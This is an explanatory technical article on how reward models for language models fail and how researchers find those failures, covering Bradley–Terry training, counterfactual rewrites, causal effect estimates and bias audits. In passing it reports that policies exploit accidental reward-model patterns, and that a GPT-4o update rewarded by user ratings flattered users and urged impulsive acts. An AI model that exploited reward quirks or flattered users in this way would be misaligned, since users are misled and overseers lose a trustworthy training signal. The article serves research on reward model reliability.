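# Finding reward model failures with and without a list of preference attributes

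## What a reward model is and what counts as a failure

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a response to a prompt with a single number, meant to predict how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models to train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and to pick the best of several answers to a question. A reward model sometimes fails by scoring a bad answer above a good one. Most methods for finding these failures start with a list of properties that people suspect of misleading the model, such as length, harmlessness or flattery. The researcher changes one of these properties in a response and checks how the score changes. This can miss failures caused by properties that aren't on the list. In 2025 and 2026, several groups proposed ways to search without a list or to have a language model write it.

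To compare these methods, we need to agree on what counts as a failure. This is difficult because the same drop in score can be an error in one case and correct in another.

### Where the number comes from and where it goes

Engineers train a reward model on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label showing which one people preferred. They usually start with an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into a single score. Training then adjusts the whole model so that preferred responses score higher than rejected ones.

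The standard training rule goes back to a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it as follows. Suppose every item has a hidden strength p, and a judge picks item 1 over item 2 with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Write each strength as e raised to a score r, and the probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. For a prompt x with preferred response y₊ and non-preferred response y₋,

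P(y₊ beats y₋) = σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) ).

If the preferred response in a pair scores 2.0 and the other scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5, the predicted preference is σ(1.5), or about 82 per cent, and the loss is about 0.20. If the label were reversed, the model would have given the labelled winner only an 18 per cent chance, and the loss would be about 1.70. The gradient on the scores would also be about four and a half times as large, because it is proportional to the probability the model gave to the outcome opposite to the label, whether or not the label is correct.

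Adding the same constant to every score changes neither the reward model's prediction nor its loss. For example, scores of 12.0 and 10.5 give the same prediction and loss as scores of 2.0 and 0.5. A single score therefore means very little on its own, so a definition of failure has to compare two responses.

Chatbot developers use reward scores in several ways. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as giving the language model a prompt, rating its responses according to the reward signals, and updating the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. Researchers call a language model in this role a policy. Best-of-N selection gives the user the highest-scoring of N answers from the policy, without updating the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It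 keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces the score with β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), which measures how much more probable the policy π makes response y to prompt x than a frozen reference model π_ref does, with β setting the scale. Developers may still use a reward model to label the pairs.

Errors matter more in a reward model than in a model that only grades essays. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *reWordBench* that training a policy against a reward model exploits whatever accidental patterns the reward model has picked up.

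### Attributes and flips

An attribute is a property of a response, such as politeness or heavy use of bullet points, that people can name in words and judge as present or absent, or as stronger or weaker. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define an attribute as a plain-language description paired with a yes-or-no classifier, which in practice is another language model or a simple text-matching rule. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, treat attributes as matters of degree and ask a language model to make a response better or worse on one of them, such as clarity or harmlessness. An attribute list is a set of attributes that people fix before the search begins.

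A flip is a change to a response that reverses which of two responses the reward model scores higher. Jiang and colleagues edit the higher-scoring response and compare the edited version with the other response. They call the edited version a counterfactual if it now scores below the other response, and a semifactual if it still scores higher. They also improve the lower-scoring response to see whether it overtakes the other. In one of their examples, a user asks for advice about a school exam. Making the higher-scoring answer vaguer lowered its score but kept it above the other answer, while rewriting it to encourage cheating dropped it below.

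The second result counts as a flip, even though it is what anyone would want from a reward model. The definition compares the new ranking with the reward model's earlier one, regardless of whether either is correct.

### Failure cases

A failure case is a single response that the reward model ranks wrongly against some outside standard. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, give two conditions for it. The response must clearly belong to the preferred or the non-preferred class, and the score must contradict that class. Since scores mean something only in comparison, they write the contradiction as an inequality against the other member of a labelled pair. Let y₊ and y₋ be the responses that people preferred and did not prefer, and let y′₊ and y′₋ be altered versions that still belong to the same classes. Then a failure is either

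r(x, y′₊) < r(x, y₋), a false negative: a good response scores below a bad one; or

r(x, y₊) < r(x, y′₋), a false positive: a bad response scores above a good one.

Jiang and colleagues use the same inequalities for flips, but they define y₊ as the response the reward model scored higher, while Pathmanathan and Huang define it as the response people preferred. Pathmanathan and Huang also require the altered version to keep its class, and this requirement is the only difference between a flip and a failure.

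Whether a lower score is a failure depends on whether people's preference would change too. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to read a partner's messages in secret. One response declines politely, explains why and suggests talking to the partner; the other declines in four words. People prefer the first, and the reward model scores it higher, 2.0 to 0.5. An editor then rewrites the polite refusal so that it insults the person asking, and its score falls to −0.3, below the other response. The new ranking is correct, since most people would rather have a curt answer than an abusive one. Now suppose the editor instead changes only the capital letters in the polite version, so that it reads "i CAnnot hElp wiTh ThaT" and so on, and the score again falls to −0.3. In both cases, the predicted probability that people prefer the first response drops from 82 to 31 per cent. But the second edit keeps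 every word that people liked, so there the reward model has failed.

Whether the reward model has failed also depends on the other response. If that response had given working instructions for installing spyware, the insulting refusal should still have scored higher, at least for anyone who ranks harmlessness above politeness, and scoring it lower would also be a failure.

A real case from Pathmanathan and Huang is messier. The prompt asks how to launch a cyberattack on a financial institution. Their method, which uses the reward model's own score to steer the writing of a response, produced a refusal full of misspellings and erratic capitals. The reward model gave it −1.21, against 2.08 for the response that the dataset marks as non-preferred, so the second condition is met. The first condition, that the generated text belongs to the good class, takes some argument. The response that the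 dataset marks as preferred, which scored 3.28, describes how to carry out an attack, so the refusal belongs to the good class because it is harmless, and hardly because it resembles the preferred response. It is still a failure case, since a response that declines to help with a crime scored below one that helps. The example doesn't show whether the capitals, the spelling or the refusal itself lowered the score, and finding the cause is a separate task.

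Their printed example of a false positive is weaker. Misspelt instructions for stealing personal data scored 6.03, while the dataset's preferred response scored 3.38. That response also explains how to steal personal data, so the two differ little in harmlessness, and the misspelling is the main reason to count the higher score as a failure.

Few small edits leave a response's quality entirely unchanged, so a change in score is not always a failure. Wu and colleagues give the example of wrapping an answer in quotation marks, which preserves the meaning but could fairly lower the score slightly for style. They therefore make the same change to both responses and check only whether the ranking holds. For example, scrambling the capitals in both a polite refusal and a less polite one should leave the polite one ranked higher. Using this test, they showed that a leading reward model reversed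 its ranking after edits that changed a few words but not the meaning. In their clearest example, correct solutions to mathematics problems always put the final answer in a box and incorrect ones always put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut a reward model's accuracy from above 95 per cent to 73 per cent, although the swap did not make the correct answers any worse.

A reward model can also fail by keeping its ranking of two responses the same when it should change. For example, when someone edits a good answer to make it harmful, the model fails if it still scores that answer above a harmless one. Unedited responses can also be failure cases.

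### Biases

A bias is a repeated, undesirable preference of a reward model that people can describe in general terms. One low-scoring refusal with strange capitals is a failure case; a habit of marking down refusals with strange capitals, over many prompts, would be a bias. Wang and colleagues measure it on pairs of rewrites, which are versions of one response edited so that one has the attribute A and the other lacks it, with as little else changed as possible. They define two quantities:

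R(A) = the average of r(x, version with A) − r(x, version without A)

J(A) = the share of pairs in which a judge picks the version with A, counting ties as half.

The attribute is a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5, meaning that the reward model scores answers higher for having it but the judge tends to prefer answers without it. For instance, Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B, a widely used open reward model, scored answers about politics 0.41 higher on average when they had three spaces between words instead of one. The judge preferred the triple-spaced version in 3 per cent of pairs. The opposite error, penalising something good, needs no separate definition, because replacing A with "lacks A" reverses both inequalities.

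An average increase of that size need not produce a failure case in any given pair. Adding 0.41 to the losing response's score in the earlier example raises it from 0.5 to 0.91, which is still below 2.0. If the score had started at 1.7, the extra spaces would have raised it to 2.11, above the better answer's. A failure case also need not indicate a bias, since a reward model can score one unusual response incorrectly without making the same mistake on similar responses.

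A bias in the reward can do damage in training even when no single response looks wrong. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced ChatGPT's growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward signal designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited, that signal scored outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same task without them. A single goblin in an answer was harmless, even charming by OpenAI's account, so a person checking responses one by one might have passed them all. OpenAI found the cause only after users and employees had noticed the habit in released models, and by then it had also spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting.

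### Reference standards

Judging a reward model's score to be wrong requires an outside standard for which response is better. The obvious choice is human labels, the same kind of evidence used to train the model, but these can be unreliable. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 1.44 per cent of labels are wrong in the public dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, 38.97 per cent in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and 47.77 per cent in SHP. Random labels would be wrong about 50 per cent of the time, so either the SHP labels are close to useless or the estimate counts a good deal of honest disagreement as error.

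If 39 per cent of the HH-RLHF labels are wrong, a perfect reward model would agree with only about 61 per cent of them. The reward model that Pathmanathan and Huang trained on Anthropic's data agreed with 63.28 per cent of held-out labels. The two figures cover different selections of the data, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a disagreement between score and label is not enough to count a pair as a failure. The first condition therefore requires a response that *clearly* belongs to its class.

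Better labelling would not remove the whole problem, because some pairs of responses have no correct ranking. A reward model does not fail by preferring either response in such a pair. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too long. Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Unlike the question of who is president of the United States, this one has no factual answer.

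People can also disagree with themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o with several changes, including a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and urged them to act impulsively, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the rollout. In a small trial before release, users had seemed to like it. A signal that favours agreeable answers works correctly if the standard is users' ratings, but it is biased if the standard is OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, which discourage flattery.

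Human judgement is slow and expensive, so researchers often replace it with a strong language model acting as judge, or with a policy trained to give reliably good or reliably bad answers. These substitutes can share the faults of the reward model under test. Lambert notes that models such as GPT-4 are known to favour long answers. If the judge and the reward model both favour length, they will agree on padded responses, and the search will not record those failures.

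## How attribute-based discovery works

Attribute-based discovery takes a list of attributes, edits responses to vary each one, and records how the reward model's score changes. Pathmanathan and Huang, among others, compare their own method with the version Jiang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025. Jiang and colleagues designed their method to explain reward models rather than to find failures, though they did find some, and several of its features make sense only given that purpose.

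### Explaining a comparison

Two common ways to explain a machine-learning model's output are feature importance, which identifies the parts of the input that most influenced the output, and contrastive explanation, which changes the input and checks whether the output changes. Neither works directly on a reward score, because a single score means little on its own. Jiang and colleagues therefore explain comparisons, in which a reward model is given a prompt and two responses and in effect picks one. Each explanation is a set of edited responses, some that reverse the choice (counterfactuals) and some that don't (semifactuals).

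The edits must be readable text, which rules out deleting words at random. They must differ from one another, and they must stay close to the original so that the explanation applies only to this comparison. Each edit must also oppose the reward model's ranking by making the higher-scoring response worse or the lower-scoring one better. The method needs only the reward model's scores, so it works on any reward model that a researcher can query.

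### The fifteen attributes

The attribute list provides the variety. Each response gets one rewrite per attribute, and there are fifteen attributes:

| Attribute | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| avoid-to-answer | whether the response dodges a direct answer |
| appropriateness | style, politeness and any sarcasm |
| assertiveness | how certain and judgemental the response sounds |
| clarity | whether it is easy to read |
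| coherence | whether its contents are clear and self-contained |
| complexity | how much intellectual effort it demands of a reader |
| correctness | whether its facts are right |
| engagement | how far its style tries to involve the person asking |
| harmlessness | whether it touches on unsafe, immoral or illegal behaviour |
| helpfulness | whether it addresses the points in the question |
| informativeness | whether it offers useful knowledge |
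| neutrality | whether it is free of bias towards particular groups |
| relevance | whether it stays in the context of the question |
| sensitivity | whether it touches on personal or private information |
| verbosity | how many relevant details it has, and whether it is too long |

Many of these names came from GPT-4o. Jiang and colleagues showed it the two responses in each of their test comparisons, together with the scores, and asked which high-level attributes might have caused the difference. Their prompt gave appropriateness, clarity, harmlessness and verbosity as examples. GPT-4o returned 27 names, most often clarity, then relevance and harmlessness. They merged similar names and compared the result with attributes from earlier work, chiefly HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, two datasets that rate each response on several qualities separately. They added honesty from UltraFeedback, renaming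 it avoid-to-answer to suit their data, and left out instruction-following because their datasets do not focus on it. GPT-4o also suggested creativity, humour and empathy, which are not separate attributes in the final list.

The fifteen attributes are mostly qualities a careful reader would care about. Triple spaces between words, which raised scores in one of the reward models discussed earlier, fit under none of them, except perhaps clarity. The researchers also took GPT-4o's suggestions from the same comparisons they then used to test the method, so the list probably suits those comparisons better than others. They describe the list as a starting point for simple conversations and suggest customising it for other data.

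### Two prompts

Once the list is settled, the rewriting takes two steps. First, the researchers give GPT-4o the question, both responses, both scores and the whole attribute list, and ask it to copy out the words in one response that relate to each attribute. Second, they give it a single attribute with its definition and ask it to rewrite that response, mainly by changing the words from the first step. The new version should be worse than the other response because of that attribute if the original scored higher, and better if the original scored lower.

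They send the second prompt once per attribute, which keeps each query short, then repeat both steps for the other response. One comparison therefore takes 2 + 30 = 32 calls to GPT-4o and yields 30 rewrites, which the reward model scores.

An edit can change only two words. In the paper's example about passing a chemistry exam, the higher-scoring answer suggests revising bonding types and practising with a friend. The helpfulness rewrite replaces "bonding types" with "some things", and the harmlessness rewrite replaces "practise with" with "copy from".

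GPT-4o has to interpret the instruction to make a response better or worse on an attribute. A more correct response is obviously better, but a more assertive one may not be. The definition of verbosity covers both the number of relevant details and excessive length, so GPT-4o could make a response "worse" by cutting it or by padding it. An edit that improves a response on one attribute can also make it worse overall. In one test comparison, about betting on dog fights, GPT-4o had to improve the lower-scoring response on avoid-to-answer. It added advice on how to identify winning dogs, which made the answer more direct but also more harmful.

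### Counterfactuals, semifactuals and the preference flip rate

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. One answer recommends blotting the stain, rinsing it in cold water and then washing the shirt, and the reward model gives it 1.8. The other answer is "Just wash it", which gets 0.6. Five of the thirty rewrites might come out like this:

| Rewrite | New score | Score to compare | Result |
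|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring answer, less correct: recommends hot water and an iron | 0.1 | 0.6 | counterfactual |
| Higher-scoring answer, less clear: runs all the steps into one sentence | 1.2 | 0.6 | semifactual |
| Higher-scoring answer, less appropriate: adds a sneer about clumsy drinkers | 2.0 | 0.6 | semifactual |
| Lower-scoring answer, more informative: explains why cold water helps | 1.9 | 1.8 | counterfactual |
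| Lower-scoring answer, clearer: names the washing programme | 0.8 | 1.8 | semifactual |

Jiang and colleagues treat an attribute as strongly relevant to the reward model's choice if its rewrite is a counterfactual, and as weakly relevant if its rewrite is a semifactual. To describe a reward model's general habits, they count over many comparisons. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of comparisons in which the rewrite along that attribute reverses the ranking:

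flip rate of attribute a = (comparisons in which the rewrite along a is a counterfactual) / (all comparisons).

Suppose that, across four questions about stains, making the higher-scoring response less correct reverses the ranking in three, making it less clear reverses it in one, and making it less polite reverses it in none. The flip rates for correctness, clarity and politeness are then 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The researchers compute one set of rates for making the higher-scoring response worse and another for making the lower-scoring response better. When they ranked the attributes by each set, the two rankings had little or nothing in common. They drew 500 comparisons from each dataset. To ensure that differences in flip rate came from the models, they kept only the comparisons that all three of their reward models ranked the same way and gave every model the same rewrites. The reward model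 trained on harmlessness data reacted most to harmlessness and related attributes, as one would hope.

In the invented example, the sneer raised the score from 1.8 to 2.0, which is a fault in the reward model. The ranking stayed the same, so the rewrite counts as a semifactual and does not add to the flip rate for appropriateness. An attribute with a flip rate of 0 may therefore be one the reward model ignores or one it rewards the wrong way round, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their semifactuals mix these cases. The flip rate also depends on how close the two responses' scores were to begin with. Poor clarity lowered the score by 0.6 points, which was not enough to close a gap of 1.2 but would have reversed a comparison with a gap of 0.5.

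### How often a rewrite reverses the ranking

The main experiment tests whether the method can find counterfactuals at all. Jiang and colleagues used three public datasets: HelpSteer2 and the helpfulness and harmlessness portions of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They drew five random samples of 30 comparisons from each dataset, for a total of 150 per dataset.

The three reward models came from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, and were small and old even in 2024. *reward-model-deberta-v3-large* (v1 in the paper) and *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), or v2, each have 0.4 billion parameters, and *oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b-epoch-2.5* (2023) has 1.4 billion. OpenAssistant lists HH-RLHF among the training data for v2. Since the researchers drew their comparisons from the datasets' training portions, v2 may have been trained on some of them.

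The method was compared with two baselines, each of which also produced fifteen edits per response. One, Polyjuice, is a version of the older language model GPT-2 trained to generate counterfactual text for classification tasks. The other prompts GPT-4o for a random perturbation of the response. The HelpSteer2 results include only the GPT-4o baseline. The table gives coverage, the share of comparisons in which at least one of the fifteen edits reversed the ranking.

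| Data | Method | Higher-scoring response | Lower-scoring response | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Attribute list | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Harmlessness | Random edits | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Harmlessness | Polyjuice | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Helpfulness | Attribute list | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Helpfulness | Random edits | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Helpfulness | Polyjuice | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
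| HelpSteer2 | Attribute list | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| HelpSteer2 | Random edits | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Nearly all of the attribute method's large advantage in the last column comes from edits to the lower-scoring response. Damaging a good answer is easy, and on the helpfulness data Polyjuice did it more often than the attribute method. Making a weak answer beat its rival requires edits aimed at improving it. Only the attribute method tells its editor to make such edits, and it also supplies the rival response and both scores. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the attribute list from the effect of the instruction to improve the answer. A fairer test of the list would ask GPT-4o to make the weak answer beat the strong one without naming any attribute, which Jiang and colleagues did not try.

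An ablation tested the step that marks relevant words. Without it, the share of helpfulness comparisons in which both responses had a counterfactual (a rewrite that reverses the ranking) stayed at 0.80, but the share in which both had a semifactual (a rewrite that preserves the ranking) fell from 0.74 to 0.13. So in 87 per cent of the comparisons, all fifteen rewrites of at least one response reversed the ranking, which explains little because every attribute appears to matter. A stricter rule, which allowed changes only at the marked words, cut counterfactual coverage on the harmlessness data to 0.49. As a compromise, the method centres edits on the marked words but also allows changes elsewhere.

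The rewrites were often substantial. On a measure of changed words where 0 means an identical text, they averaged 0.65 on the harmlessness data and 0.61 on the helpfulness data. They stayed closer to the original meaning than either baseline did. On HelpSteer2 the average was only 0.31. Responses there run to about 800 words, compared with a sentence or a few in HH-RLHF, so an edit centred on a few words changes only a small part of the text. That may be why coverage was much lower on that dataset.

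A method can have high coverage without finding many failures. Jiang and colleagues split their comparisons by whether the reward model had originally agreed with the human label. On the harmlessness data, counterfactual coverage for both responses was 0.71 where it had agreed and 0.67 where it had not. On the helpfulness data, the figures were 0.78 and 0.86. They saw this as a good result, since an explanation should be available either way, but it is less helpful for finding failures. If the reward model originally scored the worse answer higher, a rewrite can count toward coverage by making that answer even worse, so that it scores below the other, which is the correct ranking.

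### Rude refusals and larger models

Jiang and colleagues found the failures in the paper by reading individual rewrites. Within each comparison, they ranked the attributes by how far each rewrite moved the score, then read the comparisons whose rankings best matched the reward model's overall flip rates. This method selects typical behaviour, so they would find an unusual failure only by luck.

The dog-fight question was one such typical case for v2. The reward model correctly scored a response that avoided the question above one that didn't. Rewriting the first response to discuss dog fights lowered its score, as it should, but rewriting it to be disrespectful or to include false information raised its score. Adding advice on identifying winning dogs also raised the other response's score, in one case above the score of the response that avoided the question.

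The researchers then ran the same rewrites through two reward models with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. At the time, these ranked 22nd and 7th on the RewardBench leaderboard, and Skywork was the best model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Both lowered the score when a rewrite put harmful detail into the refusal or called the user an irresponsible gambler, but both still gave a higher score to the response with the extra betting tips. Skywork also raised the score of a rewrite that offered to help with the harmful activity, and OffsetBias raised the score of one that used the phrase "the hell".

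Many responses in the harmlessness data avoid a harmful question by asking something like "What do you mean?" When GPT-4o was asked to make these responses less appropriate, it often inserted "the hell". The researchers gathered 110 pairs of original and rude responses and counted how often each reward model scored the rude version higher. The Pythia model did so in 75 per cent of pairs, v2 in 56, v1 in 51, OffsetBias in 30 and Skywork in 15. If the phrase had no effect on a model's scores, the figure would be about 50 per cent, so it seems to have little effect on v1 and v2, while Pythia seems biased towards rudeness. Skywork correctly scored the rude version lower in most pairs.

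The list included appropriateness but not the phrase "the hell". GPT-4o repeatedly used that phrase in its rewrites for appropriateness, and the researchers noticed this and built a test around it. A broad attribute can therefore lead to a narrow failure, but a person had to read the rewrites to find it. The check on larger models covers only one dog-fight comparison and one rude phrase. Jiang and colleagues did not repeat the coverage experiment or the flip-rate measurements on the 8-billion-parameter models.

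*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later tested the fixed list on three other reward models, built on Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral. For each of 300 response pairs, GPT-4o picked the three attributes from the list that seemed to explain the reward model's choice. A language model then strengthened each attribute in the lower-scoring response and weakened it in the higher-scoring one. Both edits moved the score in the expected direction for only 21, 23 and 19 per cent of attributes on the three reward models. When GPT-4o wrote its own explanations without a list, the figures were 36, 35 and 38 per cent.

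This is a harder test than coverage, which needs only one success among fifteen attempts. The figures may also reflect a poor choice of attributes more than the reward models' insensitivity to them. Each direction alone succeeded 25 to 30 per cent of the time, while edits that moved scores at random would have succeeded about 50 per cent of the time. Many of the chosen attributes probably did not distinguish the two responses, and the count includes those as failures. A language model judge gave the attributes at most 0.69 out of 2 for identifying real differences. He et al. suggest that such attributes can be too coarse to capture what a reward model responds to, and they object to the cost of a separate rewrite for each attribute.

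### The missing link to the reward model

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may find no counterfactual for a given comparison, and they would like to tie the editing more closely to the reward model under study. GPT-4o is given the scores of the two original responses, but it is not given the score of its own rewrite and gets no second attempt. Its edits are therefore guesses about what would change a typical reward model's score, with no feedback to help it find an unusual weakness in the model being tested. The reward-guided search of Pathmanathan and Huang, by contrast, uses the reward model while generating the response.

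*DynaCF* (2026) also uses rewrites, but for a different purpose. It changes only surface properties of the preferred response, such as formatting, verbosity, tone and stock phrases, and aims to preserve the content needed for the task. It then records how much the score gap between the two responses changes and whether their ranking flips. For example, if the gap goes from 1.5 to −0.3, the change is 1.8 and the ranking has flipped. Unlike a flip in the original method, this flip is evidence of a failure, provided the rewriting model preserved the task content.

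Jiang and colleagues had proposed that a person or a language model could label the rewrites so that developers could train reward models on them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a related training method, Crome, in which a language model creates new training examples by improving or degrading one attribute of an answer. Ideally, each edit would change only that attribute and whatever follows from it. Crome's developers consider this intractable for text and call their rewrites approximations.

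## Measuring how much one named attribute moves the score

A flip rate depends partly on how far apart the two responses scored, so it is a rough measure of how strongly a reward model responds to length or politeness. A more direct measure is the average change in score when a response gains the attribute and nothing else about it changes. Every test of a named attribute is an attempt to estimate this number, and the hard part is keeping everything else the same.

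### Why comparing averages misleads

The simplest estimate sorts a dataset into responses that have the attribute and responses that lack it, then subtracts one average score from the other:

naive estimate = average score with the attribute − average score without it.

Suppose a reward model gives 1 point to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, regardless of length. In a dataset of 100 answers, 40 of the 50 long ones are correct, but only 20 of the 50 short ones are, perhaps because people who write long answers know more. The long answers average 0.8 points and the short ones 0.4, so the naive estimate of length's effect is 0.4 points, although its true effect is zero. A larger dataset would give the same wrong result more precisely.

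*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) estimates the attribute's causal effect on the score, or average treatment effect (a term from medical trials). This effect has the same form as Wang and colleagues' R(A), but the two versions of each response must be identical apart from the attribute. A dataset almost never contains both versions, so someone has to write the missing one. *RATE* also separately estimates the effect of removing the attribute from responses that have it and the effect of adding it to responses that don't, which can differ a good deal.

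### Rewriting once and rewriting twice

The version of a response with the attribute changed is usually written by a language model, and these rewrites rarely change only one attribute. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o corrected typing errors almost every time, whatever it had been told to change. If the rewrite corrects errors in the original, the difference in score also includes the effect of those corrections.

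Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite, putting the attribute back as it was, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. The original's score drops out of the calculation. To see why this works, split a response into the attribute W (1 if present, 0 if absent), the features z that the rewriter never touches, such as topic, and the features ξ that it may change by accident, such as spelling. Suppose the score R is a sum of two parts, f(W, z) + g(ξ). For a response that has the attribute, one rewrite gives

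R(original) − R(rewrite) = [f(1, z) − f(0, z)] + [g(ξ₀) − g(ξ₁)].

The first bracket is the effect we want. The second is the rewriter's side effect, and it doesn't average out, because ξ₀ comes from the original author and ξ₁ from GPT-4o. The second rewrite restores the attribute and has accidental features ξ₂, so

R(second rewrite) − R(first rewrite) = [f(1, z) − f(0, z)] + [g(ξ₂) − g(ξ₁)].

Both accidental terms now come from the same rewriter. If it makes the same kinds of accidental change when adding the attribute as when removing it, g(ξ₂) and g(ξ₁) have the same average, so the second bracket averages to zero. For responses that lack the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it.

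Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews with an attribute that should not matter, whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that did. Two of their examples, scored by an open reward model called FsfairX, show what happens:

| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typing errors | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
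| Starts with a consonant, no added errors | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

The naive estimate from these two reviews is −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4, a heavy penalty for starting with a vowel. With one rewrite, the first review gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 and the second gives −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0, which average −1.0. With two rewrites, the first gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 and the second gives −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1, which average −0.05. GPT-4o also changed "girlfriend" to "ex-girlfriend" in the second review, but both rewrites contain that change, so it doesn't affect their difference.

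Over the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as the researchers added more errors, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. They ran a similar test on a sentiment classifier instead of the reward model, since length should hardly affect whether a review counts as positive. As they increased the share of long reviews that were positive, the single-rewrite estimate fell and the double-rewrite estimate stayed steady. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

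The method has two assumptions, and either can fail. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, but a model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and can only lose them when it shortens one. The score must also be a sum of separate effects, so that a typing error lowers it as much in a friendly answer as in a cold one. Reber and colleagues present these as conditions under which the method provably works, and suggest checking real cases by changing the correlations in the data to see whether the estimate changes. The attribute also has to make sense for the text. When GPT-4o had to make a neutral question about folding clothes more positive and then negative again, it wrote a question about clothes that are "annoyingly the same size".

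On several leading reward models of the time, the naive method gave much larger effects than the double rewrite for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known preference for long answers may be mainly a result of naive measurement. OffsetBias, which was meant to remove such preferences from FsfairX, improved less on length than it seemed to and may have started to penalise complexity.

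### What recent audits found

A reward model should respond to some attributes, such as helpfulness, so a score that changes with an attribute is not necessarily wrong. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) avoid this ambiguity in *One Bias After Another* by using questions with known answers. If a change that doesn't affect correctness makes the reward model score a wrong answer above a right one, the model has failed, and no judge is needed to determine that.

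Three of the five reward models they tested are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The other two are a model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and the small DeBERTa model from OpenAssistant that Jiang and colleagues called v2. The table gives percentages, except in the hedging column, which is in percentage points. The two length columns use school mathematics problems, and the other two columns are averages over four sets of questions.

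| Reward model | Picks the right answer when it is concise | Picks it when it is padded | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged | Sides with a user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 30.8 |

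For length, the researchers compared a wrong solution with a correct one of about the same length and with a padded version of the correct one, which averaged 477 words against 171 for the concise version. DeBERTa chose the padded solution over the wrong one far more often than it chose the concise one, which is the classic length bias. The four newer models did the reverse. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. Some of the drop may come from other changes the language model made while padding the solution, because the test has no second rewrite to cancel side effects. Choosing the wrong solution over the padded one is still a failure, because the padded one is correct.

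The test for overconfidence has no such problem, because the researchers added the same phrase, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", to answers. A right answer with this phrase should still score higher than a wrong one, but the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. When both answers were wrong, the models generally scored the confident one higher, although the hedged one is more honest.

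To test for sycophancy, the researchers included the user's guess in the prompt. They kept only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without the guess, so ignorance could not explain siding with a wrong user. Even the best model sided with the wrong user in 23.7 per cent of cases. When the user's guess was right, AllenAI-Llama-8B agreed 99.6 per cent of the time and DeBERTa only 60.2 per cent.

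The audit also found two biases that earlier work on reward models had largely missed. The first is sensitivity to the order of the options in a question. Moving the correct option between positions A and D changed accuracy, with a standard deviation of 27.7 points for DeBERTa on the mathematics questions and 7.6 for Skywork-Llama-8B. The second is sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable each of 4,800 responses was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

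This last result is weaker evidence than the others. It is a correlation across different responses, like the naive estimate, and Qwen's answers may score higher partly because they are better.

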